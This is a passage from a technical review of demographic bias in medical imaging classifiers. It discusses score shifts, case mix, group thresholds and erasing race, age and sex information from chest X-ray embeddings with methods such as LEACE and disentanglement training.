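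The random encoder's gap is harder to explain by base rates. Probes on the untrained networks of Glocker and colleagues separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of only 0.67 or 0.68, which would allow a shift of about 0.04 in log odds in the effusion example. Asian patients were easier to identify on CheXpert (0.75), but this is still far below the AUROC needed for a large shift. Unless race is easier to read from this random encoder, most of its gap probably has another cause.

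### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Chance alone produces a gap between the best and the worst of several groups, so Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large that gap would be. They resampled whole patients 1,000 times, recalculated each group's AUROC or error rate, and subtracted the group's original value. This removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only random variation. The p-value is essentially the share of resamples in which the gap between the largest and smallest of these differences is at least as large as the gap in the real data. They then corrected the p-values for the number of models tested.

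Drawing patients instead of images produces far fewer false findings of a gap. With race labels shuffled among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that treated every image as independent still found a "significant" difference in false positive rate 52% of the time. A test that drew whole patients found one 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

However, the test can easily miss a real difference in AUROC. In Boston, a difference had to reach about 0.08 in the median model to count as significant, even before the correction. Lotfinia and colleagues also checked this by shuffling the labels and then adding noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. When the noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time, compared with 64% when the difference was 0.078.

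The sensitivity results point to the same weakness. A score shift should change sensitivity as well as the false positive rate, yet no sensitivity difference was significant in either hospital. For most findings, far fewer images show the finding than lack it, so estimates of sensitivity are less precise than those of the false positive rate. AUROC also depends on these scarce positive images. Differences in the amount of data available for each measure may therefore explain part of the contrast between 107 significant differences and none.

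To show that groups are equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Askari and Golnari used such tests for a different question, whether demographic encoding predicts how easily an attacker can tell that a patient was in the training data. They counted a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole confidence interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for AUROC but did not run one.

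### Case mix as an alternative cause

A classifier with no access to demographic information can still have different error rates across groups if the groups differ in how severe their illness is, what other conditions they have, or how staff took their images.

Case mix is different from the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Sensitivity counts only patients with the disease and the false positive rate only those without it, so adding more sick patients of the same kind changes neither. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC in each group when only the frequency of disease changes. Base rates can therefore shift these error rates when the classifier learns them from the training data, but not when they change only in the test data.

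In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal diagrams to work out when the best possible classifier would have equal error rates in all groups. Only one of their scenarios guarantees this: the disease may be rarer in one group, but images from patients with the same disease status must have the same distribution in every group, and the classifier must not use group membership. Chest X-rays don't meet this condition, since networks can predict race even among radiographs labelled "No Finding". Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when there are real differences in health between the groups.

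Differences in case mix can produce different false positive rates even when a classifier ignores race. For a rough calculation with invented rates, suppose such a classifier wrongly reports an effusion in 35% of patients with some other abnormality and 5% of healthy patients. In MIMIC-CXR, 40% of White patients' images without an effusion are labelled "No Finding", compared with 46% for Black patients. The false positive rate would then be 23% for White patients and 21% for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues observed 22% and 15%, so this one difference in case mix would explain some, but not most, of the gap.

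Glocker and colleagues drew images from their test sets with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease frequencies, then measured the error rates again.

| False positive rate | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| No Finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
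| Effusion, CheXpert | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

Resampling removed most of the shift for "No Finding" but left most of it for effusion. On CheXpert, the AUROC for effusion after resampling was also lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White patients (0.87). Glocker and colleagues conclude that the network really is worse at detecting effusions in Black patients in that dataset.

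Disease frequency in the test set can't change these rates by itself, so the improvement for "No Finding" probably came from matching ages or from a different mix of illnesses among the sick patients. Black patients are about 5 years younger than White patients in MIMIC-CXR and about 8 years younger in CheXpert.

Encoded demographics could still be a cause. A network may raise its "No Finding" scores for everyone who looks young, because young people are healthy more often. Black patients would then get higher scores on average because they are younger, and matching the ages would remove the difference. The race gap would come from both the test set's composition and encoded age.

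Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's network on the other hospital's patients, and the shifts stayed largely the same. Among Boston patients, the Stanford network detected 82% of effusions in White patients and 75% in Black patients, with false positive rates of 22% and 14%. They took this as a sign that the differences may come from the makeup of the test sets rather than from bias in the networks. But effusions are rarer in Black patients at Stanford too (33% of images, compared with 41% for White patients), so both networks could have learned to lower Black patients' scores.

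Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view. The false positive rate still differed significantly in 88 of the 117 models, compared with 114 when they matched only the hospital. Some of this drop must come from the smaller groups, which make differences harder to detect. Age band and view therefore don't explain most of the shift, but racial groups matched this way could still differ in severity of illness.

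Neither team tried the more direct test of changing the classifier's training data instead of the test data. Researchers could resample the training patients until a finding is equally common in every racial group, refit the logistic regression on the same frozen embeddings, and measure the error rates on the same test patients. The shift should shrink if the classifier had learned it from unequal base rates, and mostly remain if it came from case mix.

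### Age affects ranking as well

Unlike with race, the models also rank patients less accurately in some age groups. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age differences in AUROC in 64 of the 117 models and in false positive rate in 116. AUROC also differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models, but these differences largely reflected age, since none remained significant when the researchers compared patients in the same age band.

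CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, give a more extreme example. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three frozen encoders: MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. Classifiers on their embeddings missed 63 to 80% of the clots in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31 to 41% in patients aged 75 to 90. The age gap was larger than the gaps by race, ethnicity or gender.

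A score shift may contribute to this gap but can't fully explain it. For the younger patients, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance, and changing the threshold can't fix that. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the clots in younger patients would also flag 79% of the younger patients without one.

All three encoders were mediocre at this task across all patients, with AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.684, compared with 0.721 for an existing model. The poor results for young patients may therefore be due more to the encoders' general weakness on lung clots than to demographic encoding.

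The audit also trained classifiers adversarially to hide age. This reduced MedImageInsight's gap from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered AUROC by only 0.011. The companion paper *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found the same method unreliable for BiomedCLIP. The difference would make sense if MedImageInsight's gap was mostly a score shift and BiomedCLIP's was mostly poor ranking. The papers instead attribute it to BiomedCLIP's embeddings not being expressive enough to separate age from disease.

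### Separate thresholds

If the only problem is a score shift, the simplest remedy is to move the threshold. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, for a yes-or-no decision, adjusting scores for prior odds is equivalent to adjusting the threshold. A classifier that lowers Black patients' scores by 0.44 points therefore applies a stricter threshold to them, even though no one chose it. Lowering their threshold by 0.44 points restores a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 26% without retraining.

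*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves that when a classifier must flag nearly equal shares of each group, accuracy is highest with a separate threshold for each group. But flagging equal shares is a questionable aim in diagnosis, because a group with less disease should usually have fewer positive results.

One objection is that separate thresholds treat patients with the same estimated risk differently. In the effusion example, the classifier would flag a Black patient with a 15% risk of effusion but not a White patient with a 20% risk. Only 37% of the Black patients it flagged would have an effusion, compared with 54% of the White patients. Some inequality of this kind is unavoidable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, which can be written as

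false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If π differs between two groups, their sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV can't all be equal unless the classifier is perfect. A hospital has to decide which of them matters most for the disease in question.

Race-specific thresholds also require each patient's race as an input. Hospital records often omit race or list it differently from one visit to the next, and many doctors and patients would object to a diagnosis that depends on it. Glocker and colleagues point out that any technical correction has to respect ethical limits and regulation, but that fair results may sometimes require information about group membership.

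Setting a separate threshold for each group is less reliable when a group is small. If a hospital sets a group's threshold from only 50 patients with the disease, a threshold meant to catch 80% of cases could easily catch 70% or 90%. That error is as large as many of the gaps between groups that separate thresholds are supposed to remove.

Setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view requires no racial data, because the image file usually records the view. Lotfinia and colleagues list William Lotter's results with this method on MIMIC-CXR. The largest difference between racial groups in the share of abnormal radiographs detected fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points for a network trained in Boston, and from 7.5 to 5.4 for one trained at Stanford. The differences in false positive rate shrank less, from 9.2 to 7.9 points and from 10.9 to 10.5, respectively. So part of the gap in missed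 illness seems to come from how hospitals take the X-rays.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the thresholds before retraining a model, although they did not test any threshold method. A threshold that works in one hospital also needs to be checked in the next. If only the frequency of disease differs there, the proof by Asiaee and Aryan implies that the error rates will stay the same but the PPV will change. In the effusion example with lowered scores, the PPV for Black patients would fall from 48% to 20% in a clinic where only 5% of them had an effusion. The error rates can change too if the new hospital's patients are less severely ill or if it takes more of its X-rays with portable machines.

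## What happens when demographic information is erased

If demographic information in an embedding makes a classifier's errors unequal across groups, erasing it should make them more equal. Two studies from 2026 tested this on frozen chest X-ray embeddings. Askari and Golnari found that erasing sex, race and age narrowed the gap in underdiagnosis between younger and older patients. Kim and colleagues subtracted from each embedding whatever a linear regression predicted from the demographic attribute, and found that the gaps between groups stayed the same. The two studies measured different kinds of gap, which may explain why their results differ.

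### How LEACE equalises group averages

Askari and Golnari used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes embeddings so that linear probes can no longer predict an attribute from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss such as the logistic loss, replacing each patient's embedding with their group's average never raises a linear probe's average loss. If all groups have the same average, this replacement gives every patient the same embedding, so the probe must give everyone the same score.

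Many changes would equalise the averages. LEACE is the linear one that moves the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. It replaces an embedding x with

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding of all patients. The matrix W whitens the embeddings, which means that it rescales them until they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the directions in which the whitened group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes just one direction out of 768.

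With two groups, an ordinary probe fitted by least squares can produce the same result. Its scores are first shifted and rescaled so that they average zero across all patients and the two group averages differ by 1. The erased embedding is then the patient's original embedding minus the product of the patient's score and the difference between the groups' average embeddings.

Here is an example with two women, two men and embeddings of two numbers, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues:

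| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Second woman | (−3, −2) | (−3, −3) |
| First man | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Second man | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

Before erasure, the second number in each embedding minus the first is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so a linear probe separates the sexes perfectly. Erasure changes the average embedding from (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men to (0, 0) for both, and every linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5. But the square of the first number is 9 for the women and 1 for the men, so a nonlinear probe still separates them perfectly. Setting the second number to zero would also have equalised the averages, but it would have moved the embeddings six times as far in mean squared distance.

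A classifier can still treat two groups differently when their averages are equal. If it flags everyone whose first number is above 2, it flags one of the two women and neither man. Belrose and colleagues write that linear classifiers on erased embeddings satisfy "statistical parity", which they define as equal average scores. The term usually means equal shares of positive results.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe fitted and scored on the data used to fit LEACE gets exactly 0.5 by construction, so this score is not evidence about new patients.

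Fitting LEACE requires each patient's recorded attribute, but applying it to new patients does not. Kim and colleagues' method and a similar one that Tobias Weber and colleagues tested in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* do require the attribute for new patients, because they subtract a vector that depends on it.

Trying to erase information can make it easier to recover. He and colleagues used Weber's method to remove signs of a chest tube, then trained a small neural network to predict which patients with the same diagnosis had one. Its AUROC was higher than before the removal by between 0.066 and 0.142, depending on the encoder, probably because the subtraction left a trace of the label. The same effect may help explain why a neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 after Kim and colleagues tried to remove that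 information.

### The age gap after erasure

Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together from the BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO embeddings of 15,000 CheXpert patients. They trained small neural networks on 10,500 patients to detect the CheXpert findings, used another 1,500 to set one cut-off per finding, and tested on the remaining 3,000. They measured how often the networks wrongly labelled sick patients "No Finding" in each group, and compared that rate with the rate in the largest group, which for age was patients aged 60 to 80. They ran the procedure three times, with new splits and starting weights each time.

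| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 versus 60 to 80 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 versus 60 to 80 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black versus White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure reduced the gap for patients under 40 by two thirds on BiomedCLIP (95% interval for the absolute reduction: 0.073 to 0.153) and by a quarter on RAD-DINO (0.027 to 0.042). It also lowered the average AUROC for disease by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

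The race gaps did not clearly change. On BiomedCLIP the gap between Black and White patients roughly halved, but its interval included zero, and on RAD-DINO it barely changed. The gap between women and men was close to zero before and after erasure.

The changes across age bands fit the score-shift explanation, which is that a classifier able to estimate age misses more illness in younger patients. With the original BiomedCLIP embeddings, the gaps fell steadily with age, from 0.167 in the youngest band to 0.086, 0 and then −0.027 in patients aged 80 or over. After erasure, they were 0.054, 0.035, 0 and 0.035, so they no longer fell steadily.

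Erasure left more age information in RAD-DINO than in BiomedCLIP. A small neural network's AUROC for age fell from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP but only from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO. The diagnostic networks were also nonlinear and could have used the remaining age information, which may be why the age gap shrank less on RAD-DINO.

Sex was even harder to erase. On RAD-DINO, the neural network still predicted it with an AUROC of 0.994, and a linear probe reached 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest that the linear probe beat chance because they had fitted LEACE on single images but trained the probe on each patient's average embedding.

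The size of the effect is uncertain. The intervals come from only three runs, and Askari and Golnari call them crude. They also fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including the test patients, so a hospital that fits it on past patients may see a smaller effect on new ones. A gap can also narrow because the comparison group does worse, so the gaps alone don't show whether younger patients were better off.

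Askari and Golnari don't describe a control that removed random directions. Belrose and colleagues used one when they erased information about parts of speech from language models. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, erasing this information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A similar control would show whether removing age information in particular shrank the age gap.

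Belrose and colleagues also found that refitting a classifier after erasure can undo part of the benefit. They erased gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. The gap between women and men in the share of professions correctly identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084, then rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings. Askari and Golnari trained their diagnostic networks after erasure, so the smaller age gaps they found already include any effect of refitting.

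Askari and Golnari also tested whether demographic encoding makes patients easier to identify as part of a training set. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's radiograph uses a classifier's output to work out whether it was trained on that patient. Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how much each patient's scores differed between classifiers that had trained on them and classifiers that had not. Patients whose sex, age or race was more strongly encoded in the embedding did not show larger differences. All 72 correlations between encoding strength and this difference were equivalent to zero on CheXpert, and the only exceptions on the NIH images were six negative correlations for age. Erasing demographic information did not protect patients either, with the attack's AUROC on RAD-DINO going from 0.907 to 0.913.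 Replacing the neural network with a linear classifier lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694, with no loss in diagnostic AUROC.

### Why the two removal studies may disagree

Kim and colleagues measured differences in AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold. A shift in a group's scores changes its errors but not the AUROC within the group, so removing the shift would have changed only what Askari and Golnari measured.

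For example, suppose a classifier wrongly labels 20% of sick patients aged 60 to 80 as healthy, and the scores follow bell curves. A gap of 0.167 then means the "No Finding" scores of sick patients under 40 are half a standard deviation higher than those of the older group. If erasure reduces this shift to 0.18 standard deviations, the gap falls to 0.054. If healthy patients' scores move by the same amount, the AUROC among patients under 40 does not change.

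This is a hypothesis, because the studies differ in other ways too. Kim and colleagues used linear classifiers, MIMIC-CXR images and mostly different encoders. They removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, and removed race in a separate test. They also left out "No Finding", the only label for which Askari and Golnari analysed gaps.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by erasing age from one set of embeddings, fitting linear and nonlinear classifiers before and after, and measuring AUROC and error rates by age group in the same test patients. They would reset the shared threshold each time to keep overall sensitivity constant, and as a control they would repeat the experiment erasing random directions instead of age. If the hypothesis is right, erasing age will narrow the gaps in error rates and leave the AUROC gaps unchanged.

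Weber and colleagues showed that linear removal eliminates differences in average scores. They used embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images from Google's label-trained CXR Foundation. Before removal, a classifier's log odds of pleural effusion rose by 0.42 with each additional ten years of age and were 0.69 lower for Black than for White patients. After removal, both differences were zero, as the method guarantees. Some of the original racial difference was justified, because effusions are rarer among the Black patients in this collection.

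Weber and colleagues also report that most AUROC differences between groups shrank, which the hypothesis does not predict. But their MIMIC-CXR test set had only 257 patients, seven of them Asian. They also did not tune their classifiers, and with one encoder the average AUROC for disease on CheXpert rose by 1.83% after demographic information was removed. Discarding information should not help a well-fitted classifier, so some of the changes may come from the fitting.

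### How erasure can overcorrect

Linear erasure gives every group the same average score, even when a disease is more common in one of them. He and colleagues showed what this does to a linear classifier. Let m be the average score of a group's healthy patients, d the distance from there to the average score of its sick patients, and π the share who are sick. The group's overall average is m + πd. If d is the same in two groups, equal overall averages require

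m₁ − m₀ = (π₀ − π₁) × d

In the earlier effusion example, π is 0.27 for White and 0.16 for Black patients, and d is 1.5. Erasing race would therefore raise Black patients' scores by 0.165 relative to White patients with the same disease status. At a threshold that detects 80% of effusions in White patients, the classifier would detect 84% in Black patients, and its false positive rate would be 26% for White patients and 31% for Black patients. If the classifier instead made full use of the base rates, it would detect 66% of Black patients' effusions at the same threshold. Erasure would thus change the detection rate for Black patients from 14 percentage points below the rate for White patients to 4 points above it.

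Something similar may have happened to the oldest patients in Askari and Golnari's study. On BiomedCLIP, erasure changed their underdiagnosis gap relative to patients aged 60 to 80 from −0.027 to 0.035. Before erasure, the networks missed illness less often in the oldest patients than in the younger group, and afterward they missed it more often. However, the formula strictly applies only to linear classifiers, and these were neural networks.

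He and colleagues proved that when a disease is more common in one group than the other, a linear classifier on erased embeddings can't both separate sick from healthy patients and give the two groups equal average scores among patients with the same disease status. They therefore changed LEACE to equalise the groups' averages separately among sick and healthy patients. Fitting this version also requires disease labels, but applying it to a new patient does not.

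They tested both versions on 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, by erasing signs of a chest tube and then detecting pneumothorax, which these tubes often treat. On RAD-DINO embeddings, ordinary LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, while the new version lowered it only to 0.865. After ordinary LEACE, the classifier was worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in those without one. A small neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021.

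This is an extreme case, because 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. Sex, age and race have much weaker links to most findings, which fits the small drop in AUROC in Askari and Golnari's study. The version by He and colleagues might narrow the gaps for sex, age or race without overcorrecting, but they did not test it on these attributes.

### Whether embeddings should be free of demographics

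Eike Petersen and colleagues argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing all demographic information is the wrong goal. They reason that if an embedding is completely independent of race, any score calculated from it is too, so a classifier with a shared threshold flags the same share of every racial group.

If a disease is more common in one group, a classifier that flags an equal share of each group must make mistakes. A perfect classifier for the MIMIC-CXR effusions would flag 27% of White patients' radiographs and 16% of Black patients', so its output would carry information about race. If a classifier had to flag equal shares, its error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 11 percentage points, by a theorem of Zhao and Gordon that Petersen and colleagues cite.

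A less strict requirement is that the embedding be independent of race among patients with the same disease status. Sick patients then have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do healthy patients. Any shared threshold therefore gives every group the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The embedding can still carry information about race, because the disease is more common in one group.

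Erasing demographic information completely means giving every group the same distribution of embeddings. If disease frequency differs between groups, scores computed from these embeddings can't be accurate risk estimates in every group, because the same score corresponds to a different risk in each. Erasure can also hide real differences in illness. If Black patients had larger effusions on average, the encoder would have to give a large effusion in a Black patient the same embedding as a smaller one in a White patient. Patients of different races with effusions of the same size would then get different embeddings.

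Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance is not sufficient for fairness. A classifier can give each group the same share of positive results and still have different error rates across groups, and an embedding that is independent of race in one hospital's data may not be in another's. Invariance is not necessary either, because a classifier can have equal error rates without it and may ignore the demographic information in an embedding.

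They even see a possible advantage in encoding demographic information. A network could learn the physical features that matter for a disease on a continuous scale instead of having to rely on categories such as race, which might help patients of mixed race. They acknowledge that whether networks learn this is an open question.

The argument is sound if the embedding is completely independent of the attribute, but linear erasure achieves much less. RAD-DINO's embeddings were still far from independent of sex after LEACE. For partial removal, Shkabrii and colleagues proved that the largest possible difference between groups' average scores from a linear classifier shrinks as the statistical dependence between embedding and attribute weakens. This is only an upper limit, so strong dependence doesn't imply a large difference.

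The best reply to Petersen and colleagues is Yang and colleagues' finding that weaker demographic encoding predicted small error gaps at outside hospitals better than a small gap in Boston did. But the two positions are compatible. Petersen and colleagues object to strict invariance, and they accept that methods may help if they only discourage unnecessarily strong encoding. Yang and colleagues' networks still encoded demographics, though less strongly. Those networks were also trained on disease labels, so the finding may not carry over to frozen self-supervised encoders.

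### Separating disease and demographic features in training

Another approach trains the encoder to keep disease and demographic features apart. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) trained one DenseNet to output two vectors, one for disease and one for age, sex and ethnicity. Diagnosis uses only the disease vector. The training loss penalises correlations between the two vectors among patients with the same disease status. It also applies a penalty when patients with similar disease vectors tend to have similar demographic vectors. Another term draws together the disease vectors of patients from different groups whose disease looks similar.

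They tested the method on 34,809 CheXpert images and four labels, with eight groups defined by sex, age (under or over 60) and ethnicity (White or non-White). The equalised-odds gap combines differences between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate. The last two columns show how accurately a small neural network predicted sex and age from the disease vectors. All values in the table are percentages.

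| Training method | Equalised-odds gap | AUROC gap | Average AUROC | Accuracy for sex | Accuracy for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.41 | 5.95 | 83.80 | 86.22 | 72.32 |
| DANN (adversarial removal) | 15.73 | 5.56 | 81.83 | 85.95 | 70.94 |
| GroupDRO | 12.43 | 5.42 | 82.07 | 85.63 | 71.98 |
| Disentanglement | 10.86 | 5.01 | 83.36 | 82.50 | 69.43 |

In Sun and colleagues' study, disentanglement reduced the equalised-odds gap by nearly a third and lowered AUROC by less than half a percentage point. They give no confidence intervals for the gaps, and comparing the extremes of eight groups tends to inflate the gaps.

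It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing demographic information, since a neural network could still predict sex in 82.5% of cases. Without the two penalties that separate disease from demographics, the gap rose to 17.72, so the penalties seem to contribute. With the penalties but without the step that draws similar patients together, the gap was 14.28, only slightly better than ordinary training. GroupDRO, which does not try to remove demographic information, narrowed the gap by three points and left sex and age almost as predictable as before.
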